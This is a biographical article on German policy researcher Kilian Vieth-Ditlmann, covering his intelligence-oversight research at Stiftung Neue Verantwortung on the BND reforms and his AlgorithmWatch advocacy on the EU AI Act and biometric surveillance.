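# Kilian Vieth-Ditlmann: career from intelligence oversight research to head of policy at AlgorithmWatch

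## Education, early research and career record

Kilian Vieth-Ditlmann is a German policy researcher and advocate. He is Head of Policy at AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies and campaigns on the social effects of algorithms and artificial intelligence (AI). According to his AlgorithmWatch staff page, he focuses on the sustainability of AI and on algorithmic decision-making in the public sector, in which software makes or prepares decisions about people. Before that, he spent at least four years at Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (SNV), a Berlin think tank, working on surveillance law and the control of secret services. His earlier work appears under the name Kilian Vieth.

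### Studies and first posts

His profile on aboutintel.eu, a European discussion forum on surveillance and democracy, gives the fullest account of his education. He has a bachelor's degree in Public Management and Governance from Zeppelin University in Friedrichshafen and a dual master's degree in Political Science and European Affairs from Freie Universität Berlin and Sciences Po Paris. The profile gives no years for either. The Org's *Kilian Vieth* also lists internships at the digital rights news site Netzpolitik.org and the federal environment ministry, but the site is a commercial directory of company staff and a weaker source than his employers' own pages.

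His first recorded job was at a communications consultancy in Berlin, where he worked on political campaigns for two years as a consultant and project manager. Judging by the order in reframe[Tech]'s author profile *Kilian Vieth*, published by the Bertelsmann Stiftung's project on algorithms, he then joined the Centre for Internet and Human Rights (CIHR) at the European University Viadrina in Frankfurt (Oder). He worked on several research projects there and kept a fellowship after he left. According to its *About us* page, the centre originated with scholars who found much of the debate about the internet and human rights too simple and too thin on evidence.

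### Stiftung Neue Verantwortung

By the summer of 2017 he was running a project on surveillance reform in Europe at SNV, an independent non-profit that works on technology and society. SNV, now called interface, brings together people from government, companies, civil society and universities to draft and test policy proposals. It receives money from foundations, public bodies and corporate donors. *Caught in the Act?* (2021), a report he co-wrote at SNV, is now on the interface website.

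At SNV, he worked on intelligence oversight, the control of secret services by courts, parliaments and independent bodies. People who do not know that a secret service is reading their messages have no reason to go to court, so oversight bodies act in their place. Some must approve surveillance before it starts, while others inspect afterwards what data the service collected and how it used them. Vieth-Ditlmann managed a network of European oversight officials and, from 2019, did research for GUARDINT, a consortium of institutes in Germany, France and Britain that studied how well such oversight works.

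Vieth-Ditlmann's writing from before 2021 appears under the name Kilian Vieth. GUARDINT's notice *Policy analysis* (October 2020) credits an article on hacking powers to Kilian Vieth and Charlotte Dietrich. An SNV report from November 2021 gives his name as Kilian Vieth-Ditlmann.

### AlgorithmWatch

The SNV report *Caught in the Act?* (Vieth-Ditlmann and Wetzling, 2021) described him as a researcher at SNV on 25 November 2021. The earliest dated record of him at AlgorithmWatch is from 18 July 2023, when the organisation's entry in the German parliament's public lobbying register listed him as one of five employees who lobbied directly (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2023). He therefore changed jobs between those dates, probably in 2022 or 2023, though the last five weeks of 2021 are also possible. GUARDINT held its kick-off meeting in May 2019 as a three-year project,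 so a move around its end in 2022 would fit, but nothing in the record confirms it.

AlgorithmWatch is a non-profit company with offices in Berlin and Zurich. It lists Lorena Jaume-Palasí, Lorenz Matzat, Matthias Spielkamp and Katharina Anna Zweig as its founders. It combines journalistic and academic research with advocacy, and is funded mainly by grants and donations, which came to about €1.9 million in 2025 according to the Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026). Lobbying, as the register narrowly defines it, is a small part of its work. The 2026 entry lists seven people who do it, including Vieth-Ditlmann, but their lobbying in 2025 added up to about half of one full-time job.

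In March and May 2024 he was deputy head of Policy and Advocacy. AlgorithmWatch's current staff page lists him as Head of Policy, though The Org still lists him as "Deputy Team Lead for Policy & Advocacy". He was promoted after May 2024, but the available sources do not give an exact date. Author boxes on AlgorithmWatch's website do not help date the promotion, because they show his present title even on old articles.

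| Post | Organisation | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant and project manager, political campaigning | Communications consultancy, Berlin | Two years, before CIHR |
| Researcher, later fellow | Centre for Internet and Human Rights, Frankfurt (Oder) | Research post ended by summer 2017; start not dated |
| Project manager and researcher | Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, Berlin | From summer 2017 at the latest to at least 25 November 2021 |
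| Policy staff | AlgorithmWatch | Joined between 25 November 2021 and 18 July 2023 |
| Deputy head of Policy and Advocacy | AlgorithmWatch | In post in March and May 2024 |
| Head of Policy | AlgorithmWatch | Since some point after May 2024 |

Much of his work in the last two posts concerns the AI Act, the EU regulation that sets duties for AI systems according to the risk of their use. The Act prohibits some uses, such as scoring people's social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified disadvantages. High-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, are legal but carry added duties such as documentation and human oversight. Some other systems must meet transparency rules. For example, chatbot providers must make sure users know they are talking to a machine. Most remaining software, such as spam filters, carries almost no new duties. The Act came into force in August 2024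 and its prohibitions have applied since February 2025, as AlgorithmWatch noted in a statement to the federal digital ministry in October 2025. Most of the Act's provisions are technical and bind the companies that develop AI systems.

### Early writing on algorithms

Vieth-Ditlmann had written about automated decisions well before he joined AlgorithmWatch. His main text on the subject is *Teilhabe, ausgerechnet* (June 2017), a working paper he wrote with the political scientist Ben Wagner for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a large German foundation. The foundation's catalogue dates the English edition, *Calculated participation*, to 24 August 2017. The paper's subject fits his CIHR period, but he was already at SNV when the English edition came out, while Wagner was still a senior researcher at CIHR.

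In the paper, the German word *Teilhabe* ("having a share in something") means both an equal part in political decisions and fair access to what a society has to offer, such as work, housing, education and health care. Vieth and Wagner wanted a quick way to tell which algorithmic systems could affect *Teilhabe* most, so that researchers and regulators would know where to look first.

By algorithmic decision-making they meant the whole process, from collecting data to the final decision or recommendation. They thought the mathematics usually matters less than the choices people make throughout the process, when they set the goal, select the data and decide how to turn a vague idea like "relevance" into something a computer can count. Having a person approve the result at the end also changes little. If software has already ranked the job applications, for example, the person who sends out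 the invitations is unlikely to overturn its ranking. One of their public-sector cases was Poland, where the state used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, each with its own support programme, based on data that included age, gender, disability and family status.

The method starts with two yes-or-no questions. Is the system digital, and does it evaluate people or characteristics linked to them? A "no" to either ends the test with a score of zero, which is how a spell checker drops out. For everything else the user gives between zero and two points, in half-point steps, on seven criteria. In the paper's notation the potential impact on participation (PIP) is

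PIP = VA1 × VA2 × (A1 + A2 + SE1 + SE2 + C1 + C2 + C3)

VA1 and VA2 are the two opening questions, with a value of 1 for yes and 0 for no. The other letters stand for the seven criteria, so the highest possible score is 14. Vieth and Wagner worked through three full cases:

| Criterion | What it asks | Predictive policing | Platform work | Telematics car insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 Competition | How powerful is the operator, and does it have rivals? | 2 | 0 | 0 |
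| A2 Dependency | How hard is it to do without the system or to switch? | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| SE1 Self-determination | How little room is left for human judgement? | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| SE2 Adaptation | How far do people adjust their behaviour to it? | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| C1 Reach | How many people does it affect? | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C2 System change | Could it alter the basic principles of its field? | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
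| C3 Discrimination | Could it put some groups at a disadvantage? | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | | **10.5** | **7.5** | **2.5** |

Predictive policing software forecasts where crimes are likely, to help police plan patrols. The German program Precobs looks for the patterns of serial burglars. It uses the time of a break-in, the goods taken, the type of building and how the burglar got in, on the theory that one burglary makes another nearby more likely. The paper gives predictive policing full points for competition because only the police may use force, and full points for dependency because everyone relies on public safety. It gives half a point for self-determination because officers seemed to keep some judgement of their own, and one point for reach because the evidence came from a few city pilots.

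Insurance that tracks customers' driving and gives careful drivers a discount was rated far lower than a map of burglary risks because the scheme was voluntary, open only to new drivers and sold in a competitive market. The insurance may well feel more intrusive, though.

A high score means that a lot is at stake, for good or ill. Predictive policing got its two points for discrimination because it might reduce discrimination as well as make it worse. Vieth-Ditlmann and his co-author also included a favourable case from Chicago, where the city and its university used 2.5 million blood tests and 120,000 building inspections to predict which homes put children at the highest risk of lead poisoning, so that inspectors could go there first. They did not oppose automated decisions outright, and thought an algorithm could be the better choice in many cases because it can avoid the inconsistency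 and bias of human decisions.

A criterion gets zero points both when it does not apply and when the user cannot assess it. Platform work, meaning jobs that people get through services like Uber or Amazon Mechanical Turk, got zero for reach because its reach could not be assessed. With the full two points it would have scored 9.5, not far below predictive policing. Secrecy or missing data can therefore lower a score, which is a weakness in a tool for finding the systems that most need a closer look.

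The opening questions raise a harder problem. Vieth and Wagner counted predictive policing as a system that evaluates people, but the version they described in most detail rates places and past break-ins. Someone who answered "no" to the question of whether it evaluates people would get a score of zero instead of 10.5. Chicago's police also used software to pick out likely individual offenders, and for that version the answer is plainly "yes". Vieth and Wagner called the tool a first attempt, ruled out using it for absolute judgements and suggested it for workshops, where people could compare their scores and argue about the differences. A dispute over whether a burglary map evaluates people would be useful in that setting.

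The competition criterion also raises the score of almost any state-run system. Vieth and Wagner treated state power as a monopoly even where a private company supplies the software. They gave the example of visa decisions, where an applicant cannot take the request to a rival authority. This seems right, and it applies equally to the public-sector systems that Vieth-Ditlmann now works on at AlgorithmWatch.

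He and Wagner worked together again on a larger book, the *Research Handbook on Human Rights and Digital Technology* (2019), which they edited with the legal scholar Matthias Kettemann. By then Vieth-Ditlmann worked mainly on the oversight of intelligence services.

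## Control of German foreign surveillance: work at Stiftung Neue Verantwortung

At SNV, Vieth-Ditlmann worked mainly on how people outside a secret service can check what it does with intercepted messages. His closest collaborator was Thorsten Wetzling, who headed the think tank's research unit on basic rights, surveillance and democracy. Together they wrote a compendium of legal safeguards (2018), *Data-driven Intelligence Oversight* (2019) and *Caught in the Act?* (2021). In 2020 they also submitted a statement on the government's draft of a new foreign intelligence law.

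### Three projects

He coordinated SNV's European Surveillance Reform Initiative, apparently the reform project he was already running in the summer of 2017. The publication that best fits the initiative is *Upping the Ante on Bulk Surveillance* (November 2018), the compendium in which Wetzling and Vieth collected good legal safeguards and oversight practices from different countries. The match is uncertain because SNV's *Oversight and Intelligence Networks* lists the compendium under GUARDINT, a project that started six months after the compendium was published.

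SNV founded the European Intelligence Oversight Network (EION) in 2018, and Vieth-Ditlmann managed it. Intelligence services routinely share data across borders, but the officials who oversee them mostly work only within their own countries. According to Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *European Intelligence Oversight Network (EION)*, the network brought these officials together with civil society experts at workshops, each based on a discussion paper that SNV sent out in advance. It held workshops in May 2018, May 2019 and June 2022. *Data-driven Intelligence Oversight* drew directly on the 2019 workshop. Officials from Denmark, Norway, Britain, Switzerland, Belgium and Germany, among others, commented on its ideas at the workshop or in interviews.

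GUARDINT was an academic project in which SNV's partners were the WZB (a social science research centre in Berlin), Sciences Po Paris, King's College London and Lyon 3 University. According to the project, the German, French and British research funders DFG, ANR and ESRC backed it. Vieth-Ditlmann's profile on aboutintel.eu says he worked on an index of intelligence oversight and a database of surveillance law. The database was in use by November 2021, when he and Wetzling linked many of their footnotes on laws and judgments to it. The profile mentions the index only as work in progress.

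He was also a part-time editor of about:intel, the discussion forum that Wetzling founded. The parliament of Hesse invited him to testify on the state's intelligence law.

### How the BND intercepts foreign communications

The Bundesnachrichtendienst (BND), Germany's foreign intelligence service, had about 6,500 staff and a budget of €1.079 billion in 2021. One of its main methods is bulk interception: collecting large volumes of communications and filtering them afterwards, without first naming each target. Vieth-Ditlmann and Wetzling explain how this works under the 2021 law.

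The BND first needs access to a data stream. It can order a telecoms company in Germany to hand over traffic from its cables, which includes many foreign communications because so much European traffic passes through the country. The DE-CIX internet exchange in Frankfurt is one of the largest in the world. A company abroad does not have to obey such an order, but the BND can secretly break into its systems or send search terms to a friendly foreign intelligence service, which returns the matches.

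The BND may not collect the communications of Germans or of anyone in Germany under this power, so automatic filters have to remove them. To select content, meaning what people write or say, the BND must use search terms. Most are technical identifiers, such as email addresses or ranges of IP addresses. Fewer are subject terms, such as the name of a chemical used to make weapons. The BND can collect metadata, such as who contacted whom, when and from where, without search terms.

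The BND told the Federal Constitutional Court that it uses a six-digit number of search terms and collects about 270,000 human communications a day, such as phone calls and chat messages. It forwards about 260 of these, roughly one in a thousand, to the relevant departments.

### The 2020 judgment and the 2021 reform

On 19 May 2020 the Constitutional Court rejected the German government's position that the constitution did not protect foreigners abroad against this kind of surveillance. It held that the privacy of telecommunications and the freedom of the press are human rights, which bind German authorities wherever they act. Writing on about:intel three days later, Wetzling called the judgment a slap in the face for those responsible. The Court gave parliament until the end of 2021 to change the law.

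The judges did not forbid bulk interception. They accepted that the BND may need information that other states hide from Germany, even where collecting it breaks those states' laws. Their main concern was control, since foreigners abroad have almost no chance of going to court and strong independent oversight has to make up for that.

The Bundestag passed the reform on 25 March 2021, and most of it took effect in January 2022.

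| What the Court required | What parliament enacted | Assessment by Vieth-Ditlmann and Wetzling |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the volume of interception | A cap of 30 percent of the transmission capacity of all networks worldwide | Too high to matter in practice |
| Filters that keep up with science and technology | Filters that match the current state of the art | Below the Court's standard, as it covers only existing techniques |
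| Extra protection for professions such as journalists and lawyers | A ban on targeting journalists, lawyers and clerics, with exceptions that judges must approve in advance | Progress, but the BND decides who counts as a journalist |
| Independent control that resembles a court | A new Independent Control Council | Robust independence, but too few powers |
| No blocking of oversight through secrecy agreements with foreign services | Access for the Council to material from foreign services | Solved for the Council, but not for parliament's oversight committee |
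| A specific need before the BND shares bulk data abroad | Approval by the Council's judges before automated transfers | Among the most detailed rules in the world |

The Independent Control Council has six federal judges, whom parliament's intelligence committee elects for a single twelve-year term. After the BND's president signs a warrant for interception or hacking, three of the judges check whether it is lawful, and it lapses if they reject it. An administrative branch audits the areas that the judges do not cover. The government expected the Council to need 62 staff and €11.6 million a year, about 1.1 percent of the BND's budget. In 2019 Vieth and Wetzling had suspected that most European countries spent less than 1 percent of their intelligence budgets on oversight, so by that measure the Council was an improvement.

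### Technical tools for overseers

*Data-driven Intelligence Oversight* came out six months before the judgment. In it, Vieth and Wetzling argued that legal powers are of little use to overseers who review paper files while the services process data automatically. They wanted overseers to have direct access, meaning they could log into a service's systems themselves and retrieve whatever data they chose. By their count, oversight bodies in Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway, Britain, Sweden and Switzerland could already do this. Germany's data protection authority could not, and neither could its G10 Commission, which controls surveillance that affects people in Germany.

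They proposed seven tools, some of which were already in use:

| Tool | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Data minimisation verification | Searching stored data for items that the filters should have removed, such as German phone numbers |
| Hidden pattern detector | Finding suspicious patterns in the way analysts use databases |
| Data-sharing alerts | Flagging risky transfers to foreign services |
| Deletion monitor | Finding unusual peaks in the deletion of data |
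| Authorisation tracker | Tracing data back to the warrant behind it and spotting copied text in applications |
| Risk assessment | Scoring each surveillance system to decide what to inspect first |
| Oversight-carrier dialogues | Talking regularly with telecoms companies about how interception works in practice |

Several of these rely on log files, the automatic records of who opened, changed or deleted something in a computer system, and when. To find out whether analysts look people up for private reasons, an overseer first checks that the logs are complete and correct, a step that the head of the Danish oversight body's secretariat considered necessary. The overseer then establishes what normal use looks like, based on averages and extremes across all users. Software can then flag accounts that deviate from it, for example because someone opens the same file unusually often or works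 at odd hours.

At this stage the overseer has a lead but no proof. Some programs can replay a user's searches in their original order, which may show that behaviour that looked suspicious was part of an ordinary task. If it still looks wrong, the overseer can question the analyst or open an investigation. These checks depend on detailed logs, since an entry such as "file changed" gives very little information. Broad search settings produce too many false alarms, while narrow ones may find nothing.

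Deletion is easier to check, because the only question is whether the data was gone by the deadline. If a warrant allows storage for six months and someone manually deletes the data after four, the overseer can ask why. A peak in deletions just before an announced inspection would be even more interesting to the overseer. Sweden's oversight body reportedly already ran such statistics.

The risk assessment came from Denmark, where overseers score each system from 0 to 12. In an invented example, a large database of sensitive data gets 2 points for its importance, 3 because nobody checks its legal compliance, 1 for unsatisfactory internal checks, 1 for minor errors that those checks found, and 2 because the overseers have never inspected it. The total of 9 puts it in the highest risk group. Careless internal checks can lower the score because they find no errors, so Vieth and Wetzling advised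 against relying on the score alone.

They also responded to objections to heavier control. One constitutional objection was that a government needs an area of sole responsibility, and that overseers with live access to a service's systems could end up sharing its decisions. They replied that independent overseers in Denmark had this access, and that Danish and Dutch overseers had advised the executive without losing their independence. These examples show that such oversight can work, but not that the German constitution allows it. They noted that the Constitutional Court had consistently defended the government's need for room to deliberate.

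Another worry was that direct access would give hackers a new way in, or that overseers would leak secrets. Vieth and Wetzling thought overseers could follow the same security rules as the services, and knew of no leak of sensitive information by a judicial or expert oversight body. They were more convinced by the argument that overseers with little money could waste it repeating audits the services already do themselves. They proposed starting with tools that both sides would welcome, such as the deletion monitor, but keeping some independent tests even if they overlapped with the services' audits. This seems right, since an overseer who only reviews a service's own audits cannot know what those audits missed.

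### What the reform left open

In *Caught in the Act?*, Vieth-Ditlmann and Wetzling credited parliament with making Germany one of the few democracies with a comprehensive law on bulk interception, and with putting rules that had been hidden in secret orders into the statute. They also praised the Council's independence and access to BND systems, the better protection of journalists, and the data-sharing rules, which require a foreign partner service to give eight binding assurances about how it will use the data.

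Vieth-Ditlmann and Wetzling's most serious criticism of the 2021 Act was that it left foreign metadata outside most of its safeguards, although metadata can reveal a person's contacts, movements and habits. They wanted metadata and content to have equal protection. In May 2021, two months after the Bundestag's vote, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that metadata needs the same safeguards as content, which made the gap harder to defend.

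Vieth-Ditlmann and Wetzling also objected to "suitability tests", which the BND uses to find out whether a network or a search term is worth using. During a test, it may collect content without search terms and without a judge's approval. Tests of networks last up to six months and the BND can renew them indefinitely, while tests of search terms have no time limit. The BND normally has to delete the data within two or four weeks, but may first pass it automatically to the German armed forces, and the Council cannot review how they use it. The two researchers called for independent approval of these tests, as in New Zealand, and of bulk data analysis and the purchase of commercial data.

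Even in ordinary interception, the judges do not see most search terms before the BND uses them, because they only approve terms aimed at certain groups, such as EU citizens or journalists. The Council's administrative branch can check the others at random, but this achieves little because there are so many. The judges also hear only the BND's side. In Sweden, an independent representative argues for privacy when the court considers a warrant, and the oversight body controls access to the cables and can order the service to destroy data or stop collecting it. Vieth-Ditlmann and Wetzling wanted similar arrangements in Germany.

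They considered the 30 percent cap on interception almost meaningless. They cited eco, an association of internet companies, which counted about 70,000 networks in international traffic. Thirty percent of those is roughly 20,000, or 16 times the 1,250 or so networks in Germany. This comparison is rough because it treats all networks as equal, when the ten largest carry about 95 percent of all traffic. But the BND lacks the money and technology to get near the cap, however one calculates it.

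They returned to the log files discussed in their 2019 paper. The Act requires the BND to log certain deletions and transfers, but as they read it, only the BND's own staff may use these logs. They wanted comprehensive logs that the Council could analyse by computer. They also proposed a complaints procedure for foreigners, binding sanctions, public reports by the Council, and a single law and judicial approval process for all the intelligence services. At the time, the Council and the G10 Commission split oversight of even the BND's own bulk interception. The Council dealt with traffic between foreigners abroad, and the Commission with traffic between Germany and other countries.

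On 23 March 2022, about:intel published a shorter version for a wider audience, *Five things you didn't know about Germany's foreign intelligence reform*. The byline is Vieth's, though the site also lists the article among Wetzling's contributions. Its five points are that the BND may now legally hack foreign internet providers, that foreign metadata remains unprotected, that no independent body checks the filters, that suitability tests bypass independent approval, and that foreign journalists, lawyers and clerics have gained basic protection.

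The article also reports that allied services supply 50 to 60 percent of the search terms and that BND staff check about 300 terms by hand each month. At that rate, even if only 100,000 terms were in use, checking each one once would take more than 27 years.

### The law in 2026

The government has since made a stronger case for wider BND powers. According to beck-aktuell's *Nachrichtendienstreform beschlossen* (2026), the government cites increased activity by Russian, Chinese and Iranian services, and terrorist plots that Germany could stop only because foreign services provided the decisive tip, a dependence it wants to end. The Constitutional Court had also set a deadline of the end of 2026 for new rules on intercepting traffic between Germany and other countries.

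On 13 November 2026 the Bundestag passed another reform by 308 votes to 190, with 71 abstentions, according to its *Namentliche Abstimmungen* (2026). The governing Christian Democrats and Social Democrats voted for it, the far-right AfD and the Left voted against it, and nearly all the Greens who took part abstained. German bills also go to the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, and need the president's signature before they become law.

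The cabinet's draft allowed the BND to store intercepted content for up to six months and communications data for up to twelve, according to the Bundesregierung's *Intelligence services legislation to be reformed*. The BND could also act against threats itself, for example by shutting down a foreign server before a cyberattack. Shortly before the vote, the coalition amended the bill. Leisegang and Biselli (2026) reported in *An welchen Stellen Union und SPD die Geheimdienstreform ausbauen* that the BND would still be able to enter private homes in Germany and monitor journalists.

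The draft also gave the G10 Commission's tasks to the Independent Control Council, which comes close to what Vieth-Ditlmann and Wetzling had asked for in 2021. Hausding (2026), in *Bundestag reformiert das Nachrichtendienstrecht*, reported that Nina Warken, the minister responsible for the BND, said this would strengthen oversight. Ulrich Kelber, a former federal data protection commissioner, disagreed, arguing in *Maßlos, unkontrolliert und intransparent* (2026) that the government was granting unprecedented powers while weakening independent oversight, transparency and the rights of the people affected. Both could be partly right, since a single overseer can be more efficient than two and still have too little power over a service that is allowed to do much more.

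The two SNV papers do not answer the government's argument about dependence on foreign services, and neither opposes bulk interception as such. They come closest to a reply in 2019, when Vieth and Wetzling wrote that ineffective oversight is just as pressing a concern and a grave risk to democracy. Their view is a reason to expand oversight along with surveillance powers, but not to refuse those powers.

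His former colleagues have continued the work on this subject at SNV, now called interface. In February 2026, *Preventing the weakening of oversight in the German intelligence law reform* (Wetzling, 2026) called for a wider remit for the Council and closer scrutiny of intelligence collection by the armed forces. Wetzling had also written articles for about:intel on the Council's powers, military intelligence and data purchases, all of which *Caught in the Act?* had covered. By then Vieth-Ditlmann had moved to AlgorithmWatch, where he made a similar demand for a clear legal basis in the debate on biometric surveillance.

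## Biometric identification and the EU AI Act: work at AlgorithmWatch

In AlgorithmWatch's policy team, Vieth-Ditlmann comments on bills, testifies before parliaments and speaks to the press. He wrote several of the team's statements with his colleague Pia Sombetzki. In one, *Stellungnahme zum Antrag der Fraktion der FDP* (2023), they advised the parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia on a proposal to try out AI in public offices. Between 2024 and 2026 he returned several times to remote biometric identification, meaning software that recognises people at a distance by their face, voice or walk.

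### The final text of the AI Act

On 2 February 2024, EU governments voted on the final compromise text of the AI Act. In AlgorithmWatch's press release that day, *AI Act about to finally become law?* (2024), Vieth-Ditlmann welcomed the Act's basic transparency duties but said it "fails to provide adequate protections against biometric mass surveillance". The organisation counted several successes for campaigners. Some users of high-risk systems would have to assess the effects on fundamental rights, and people affected by such a system could demand an explanation and complain. It also saw large gaps, because developers had a say in whether their own systems counted as high-risk, and police and migration authorities could often avoid the main rules.

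The European Parliament adopted the Act on 13 March 2024. In *EU Parliament votes on AI Act*, a position published that day, Vieth-Ditlmann and Aszódi (2024) called the Act's limits on facial recognition minimal. Lawmakers had dropped an earlier restriction to serious cross-border offences, so a vague reference to the "threat" of a crime could now be enough to justify searching recordings for a face.

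The Act lets member states set stricter rules. In an open letter, AlgorithmWatch (2024) and 16 other organisations called on Germany's Bundestag to do so by banning every form of remote biometric identification. They reminded the governing Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats that their coalition agreement rejected biometric surveillance in two places.

### The hearing of 15 May 2024

Two months later, the Bundestag's digital committee heard nine witnesses on how much freedom the Act left Germany. The Die Linke group nominated Vieth-Ditlmann, according to Insight EU's (2024) translation of a summary by parliament's press service. Two days before the hearing, AlgorithmWatch had sent members of the Bundestag a 13-page statement, according to the Bundestag Lobbyregister's *KI-Verordnung Durchführungsgesetz* (2024).

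According to the Bundestag's verbatim record, *Wortprotokoll der 63. Sitzung* (2024), he used his opening statement to call for supervision that works for the people affected, a public register of state AI, and a complete ban on biometric identification in public spaces. Each witness had five minutes for an opening statement. After that, he depended on questions from Die Linke, which had half as much time as the larger parties.

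### Supervision

Vieth-Ditlmann argued that AI affects every area of life, so the authority that supervises it needs many kinds of expertise. He asked for an effective complaints procedure, a broad list of bodies the authority could consult about complaints, and an independent advisory board. He covered this in only a few sentences and did not say which authority should supervise AI.

Lina Ehrig, of the federation of German consumer organisations, made similar but more specific proposals. She wanted one central authority to stay responsible for a complaint from beginning to end, so that people would not have to play "ping-pong" with different offices. The advisory board she proposed would draw on civil society, research and business. It could ask the authority for information about particular AI systems and would publish its opinions, leaving out companies' confidential information.

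Kilian Groß, who heads the European Commission's unit for AI policy, was less sure that Germany needed its own board. The EU was already setting up an advisory forum, mainly for civil society, and a scientific panel, and he thought these should meet the need at EU level. He left the decision to the member states. A German board still seems useful, because an EU forum is unlikely to look into how a German office handles complaints. But without the right to information that Ehrig described, the board could only comment on what the authority chose to publish.

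A single point of contact also raises a constitutional problem. David Roth-Isigkeit, a professor of public law in Speyer, said that Germany could give supervision to a federal authority or leave it to the states. It could not set up a central federal office that worked jointly with the states' specialised authorities, because the constitution does not allow the two levels to mix their administration in this way. He saw hardly any alternative to a federal solution. A federal authority would suit Vieth-Ditlmann's demand, since a complaints office with no say over the responsible authority could do little more than pass complaints on.

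Patrick Glauner, a professor of AI in Deggendorf, did not want data protection or consumer protection bodies to supervise AI because he feared this would harm Germany's competitiveness. The Act limits the choice of supervisor for police use. According to the European Commission's *Stellungnahme der Europäischen Kommission zum Fragenkatalog zur Vorbereitung der Sitzung des Digitalausschusses* (2024), either the data protection authority or a similarly independent body should supervise high-risk AI in law enforcement, border control and justice.

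In *Schriftliche Stellungnahme*, Sombetzki (2026) commented for AlgorithmWatch on the government's draft of the German law implementing the AI Act. The committee discussed the draft at a hearing on 23 March 2026.

### The argument for a ban

Vieth-Ditlmann spent more of his time on biometric identification. He told the committee that if cameras can recognise everyone, people become walking QR codes and lose their anonymity in public. People need that anonymity to use other rights, such as the right to join a demonstration. He thought that building the infrastructure would deter people from using those rights even before anyone had misused it.

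He also said that these systems always have strong discriminatory effects, intended or not. This is a weaker reason for a permanent ban than the loss of anonymity, because developers can reduce the errors that affect some groups more than others, although police could still use an accurate system mainly against certain groups. Better accuracy makes the loss of anonymity more complete.

In real-time identification, software compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a list of wanted persons. In retrospective identification, investigators run the software on recordings. The Act bans police from using real-time identification in public spaces, with exceptions, and treats retrospective identification as a high-risk use. Vieth-Ditlmann saw no logical reason for the distinction, because both intimidate people in the same way and carry the same risks of abuse and discrimination.

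He added that the Act does not clearly define when "retrospective" identification begins. It describes real-time identification as taking place without significant delay, but sets no specific time limit. Police who analysed footage of a demonstration an hour later would still learn who had been there. Vieth-Ditlmann acknowledged that the Act forbids using retrospective systems to get around the real-time ban, but he thought the vague boundary would encourage such workarounds.

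In his view, retrospective use creates extra dangers. Investigators can combine recordings from many days and places into a profile of someone's behaviour. Authorities also have a reason to keep footage longer, because any recording might be useful later.

This part of the argument is convincing for broad searches, such as identifying everyone at a protest, but less so when police want to identify an attacker from one recording of an assault. That search starts from a known crime, whereas a live system has to scan everyone who passes. The Commission's written answers describe rules meant to keep retrospective searches narrow. Each use must be targeted and limited to what is absolutely necessary, and police need authorisation except when they first identify an offender. No one may rely on a match alone to make a decision that harms a person's legal position.

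Vieth-Ditlmann argued that German law gave no basis for either kind of identification, so the ban he wanted would largely confirm existing law. For private companies, he relied on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts the processing of biometric data. A supermarket, department store, petrol station or sports bar would need specific consent or a concrete legitimate interest, and he thought neither could be assumed. He wanted the German implementing law to state this explicitly and to cover universities, schools and other public bodies outside law enforcement.

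Ehrig gave the better reason for explicitly banning private use, even if it is already illegal. In practice, people can hardly enforce their data protection rights against operators of ordinary surveillance cameras, and video surveillance regularly tops the list of complaints to data protection authorities. An explicit ban would spare customers an argument over whether a shop had valid consent or a legitimate interest.

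### What Germany could decide

Groß explained to the committee that the Act applies directly and allows national additions only where it says so. On biometric identification it does, but the options differ:

| Use in public spaces | Rule in the AI Act | Room for national law | Vieth-Ditlmann's demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time, by police | Ban with limited exceptions, which apply only if a member state enacts them | Enact all, some or none of the exceptions | No exceptions |
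| Retrospective, by police | Legal as a high-risk use, under conditions | Stricter rules | Complete ban |
| By private companies | No general ban, but high-risk duties and data protection law apply | A ban based on data protection law | Explicit ban |

Germany could therefore keep the real-time ban by doing nothing. A German law would make the most difference for retrospective searches, which the Act permits. It would give limited protection against political change, because a later Bundestag majority could repeal it and enact the exceptions to the real-time ban.

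Roth-Isigkeit supported Vieth-Ditlmann on the law as it stood. He said authorities could no longer use the existing powers they had partly relied on, and could not act without a legal basis. He also thought parliament could ban private use at any time, preferably in the Federal Data Protection Act.

Roth-Isigkeit saw a complication for the police, because the states are responsible for averting danger, which includes much of everyday policing, and could pass their own laws on biometric identification within the limits of the AI Act. Such laws would have to meet the Constitutional Court's high standards for automated data analysis. The states' power is the most serious practical problem for the demand for a ban without exceptions, because the implementing law is federal. He suggested using the federal government's power over criminal law instead, which he called a somewhat creative solution.

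Nicole Büttner-Thiel, of the German start-up association, wanted as few national additions to the Act as possible, because most founders aim at the whole European market from the start and different national rules would slow them down. Groß's account of the Act partly answers this concern, since member states may restrict the use of an AI system but not its sale in the EU. If Germany banned police use of facial recognition, a company selling it would lose its German police customers but would not have to build a separate German product.

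Büttner-Thiel's association also proposed independent bodies to oversee AI in the armed forces and the secret services, which the Act exempts. Although Vieth-Ditlmann had spent years working on oversight of the secret services, the start-up representative raised the issue at the hearing, in reply to a question from the AfD.

Glauner doubted that Europe needed the Act. He argued that AI was already subject to other laws and that the Act defined AI and high-risk systems too vaguely. Vieth-Ditlmann likewise said that the GDPR already barred private facial recognition, but he wanted a clearer rule, whereas Glauner wanted fewer rules.

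### The case for police use

None of the nine witnesses represented the police. Part of the case for police use is in Article 5 of the Act, which lists the purposes for which member states may allow real-time identification. Police may use it to look for missing people and for victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in serious crimes such as murder. A judge or an independent authority normally has to approve its use first.

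A ban without exceptions would stop police from searching station cameras for an abducted child. Vieth-Ditlmann did not discuss such a case at the hearing. One reply, based on his point about infrastructure, is that cameras and software installed for a rare emergency stay in place all year, and everyone who passes knows they could be switched on, even if a judge limits the searches. Whether this justifies giving up the camera search depends on how strongly the cameras deter people, and he gave the committee no evidence on that.

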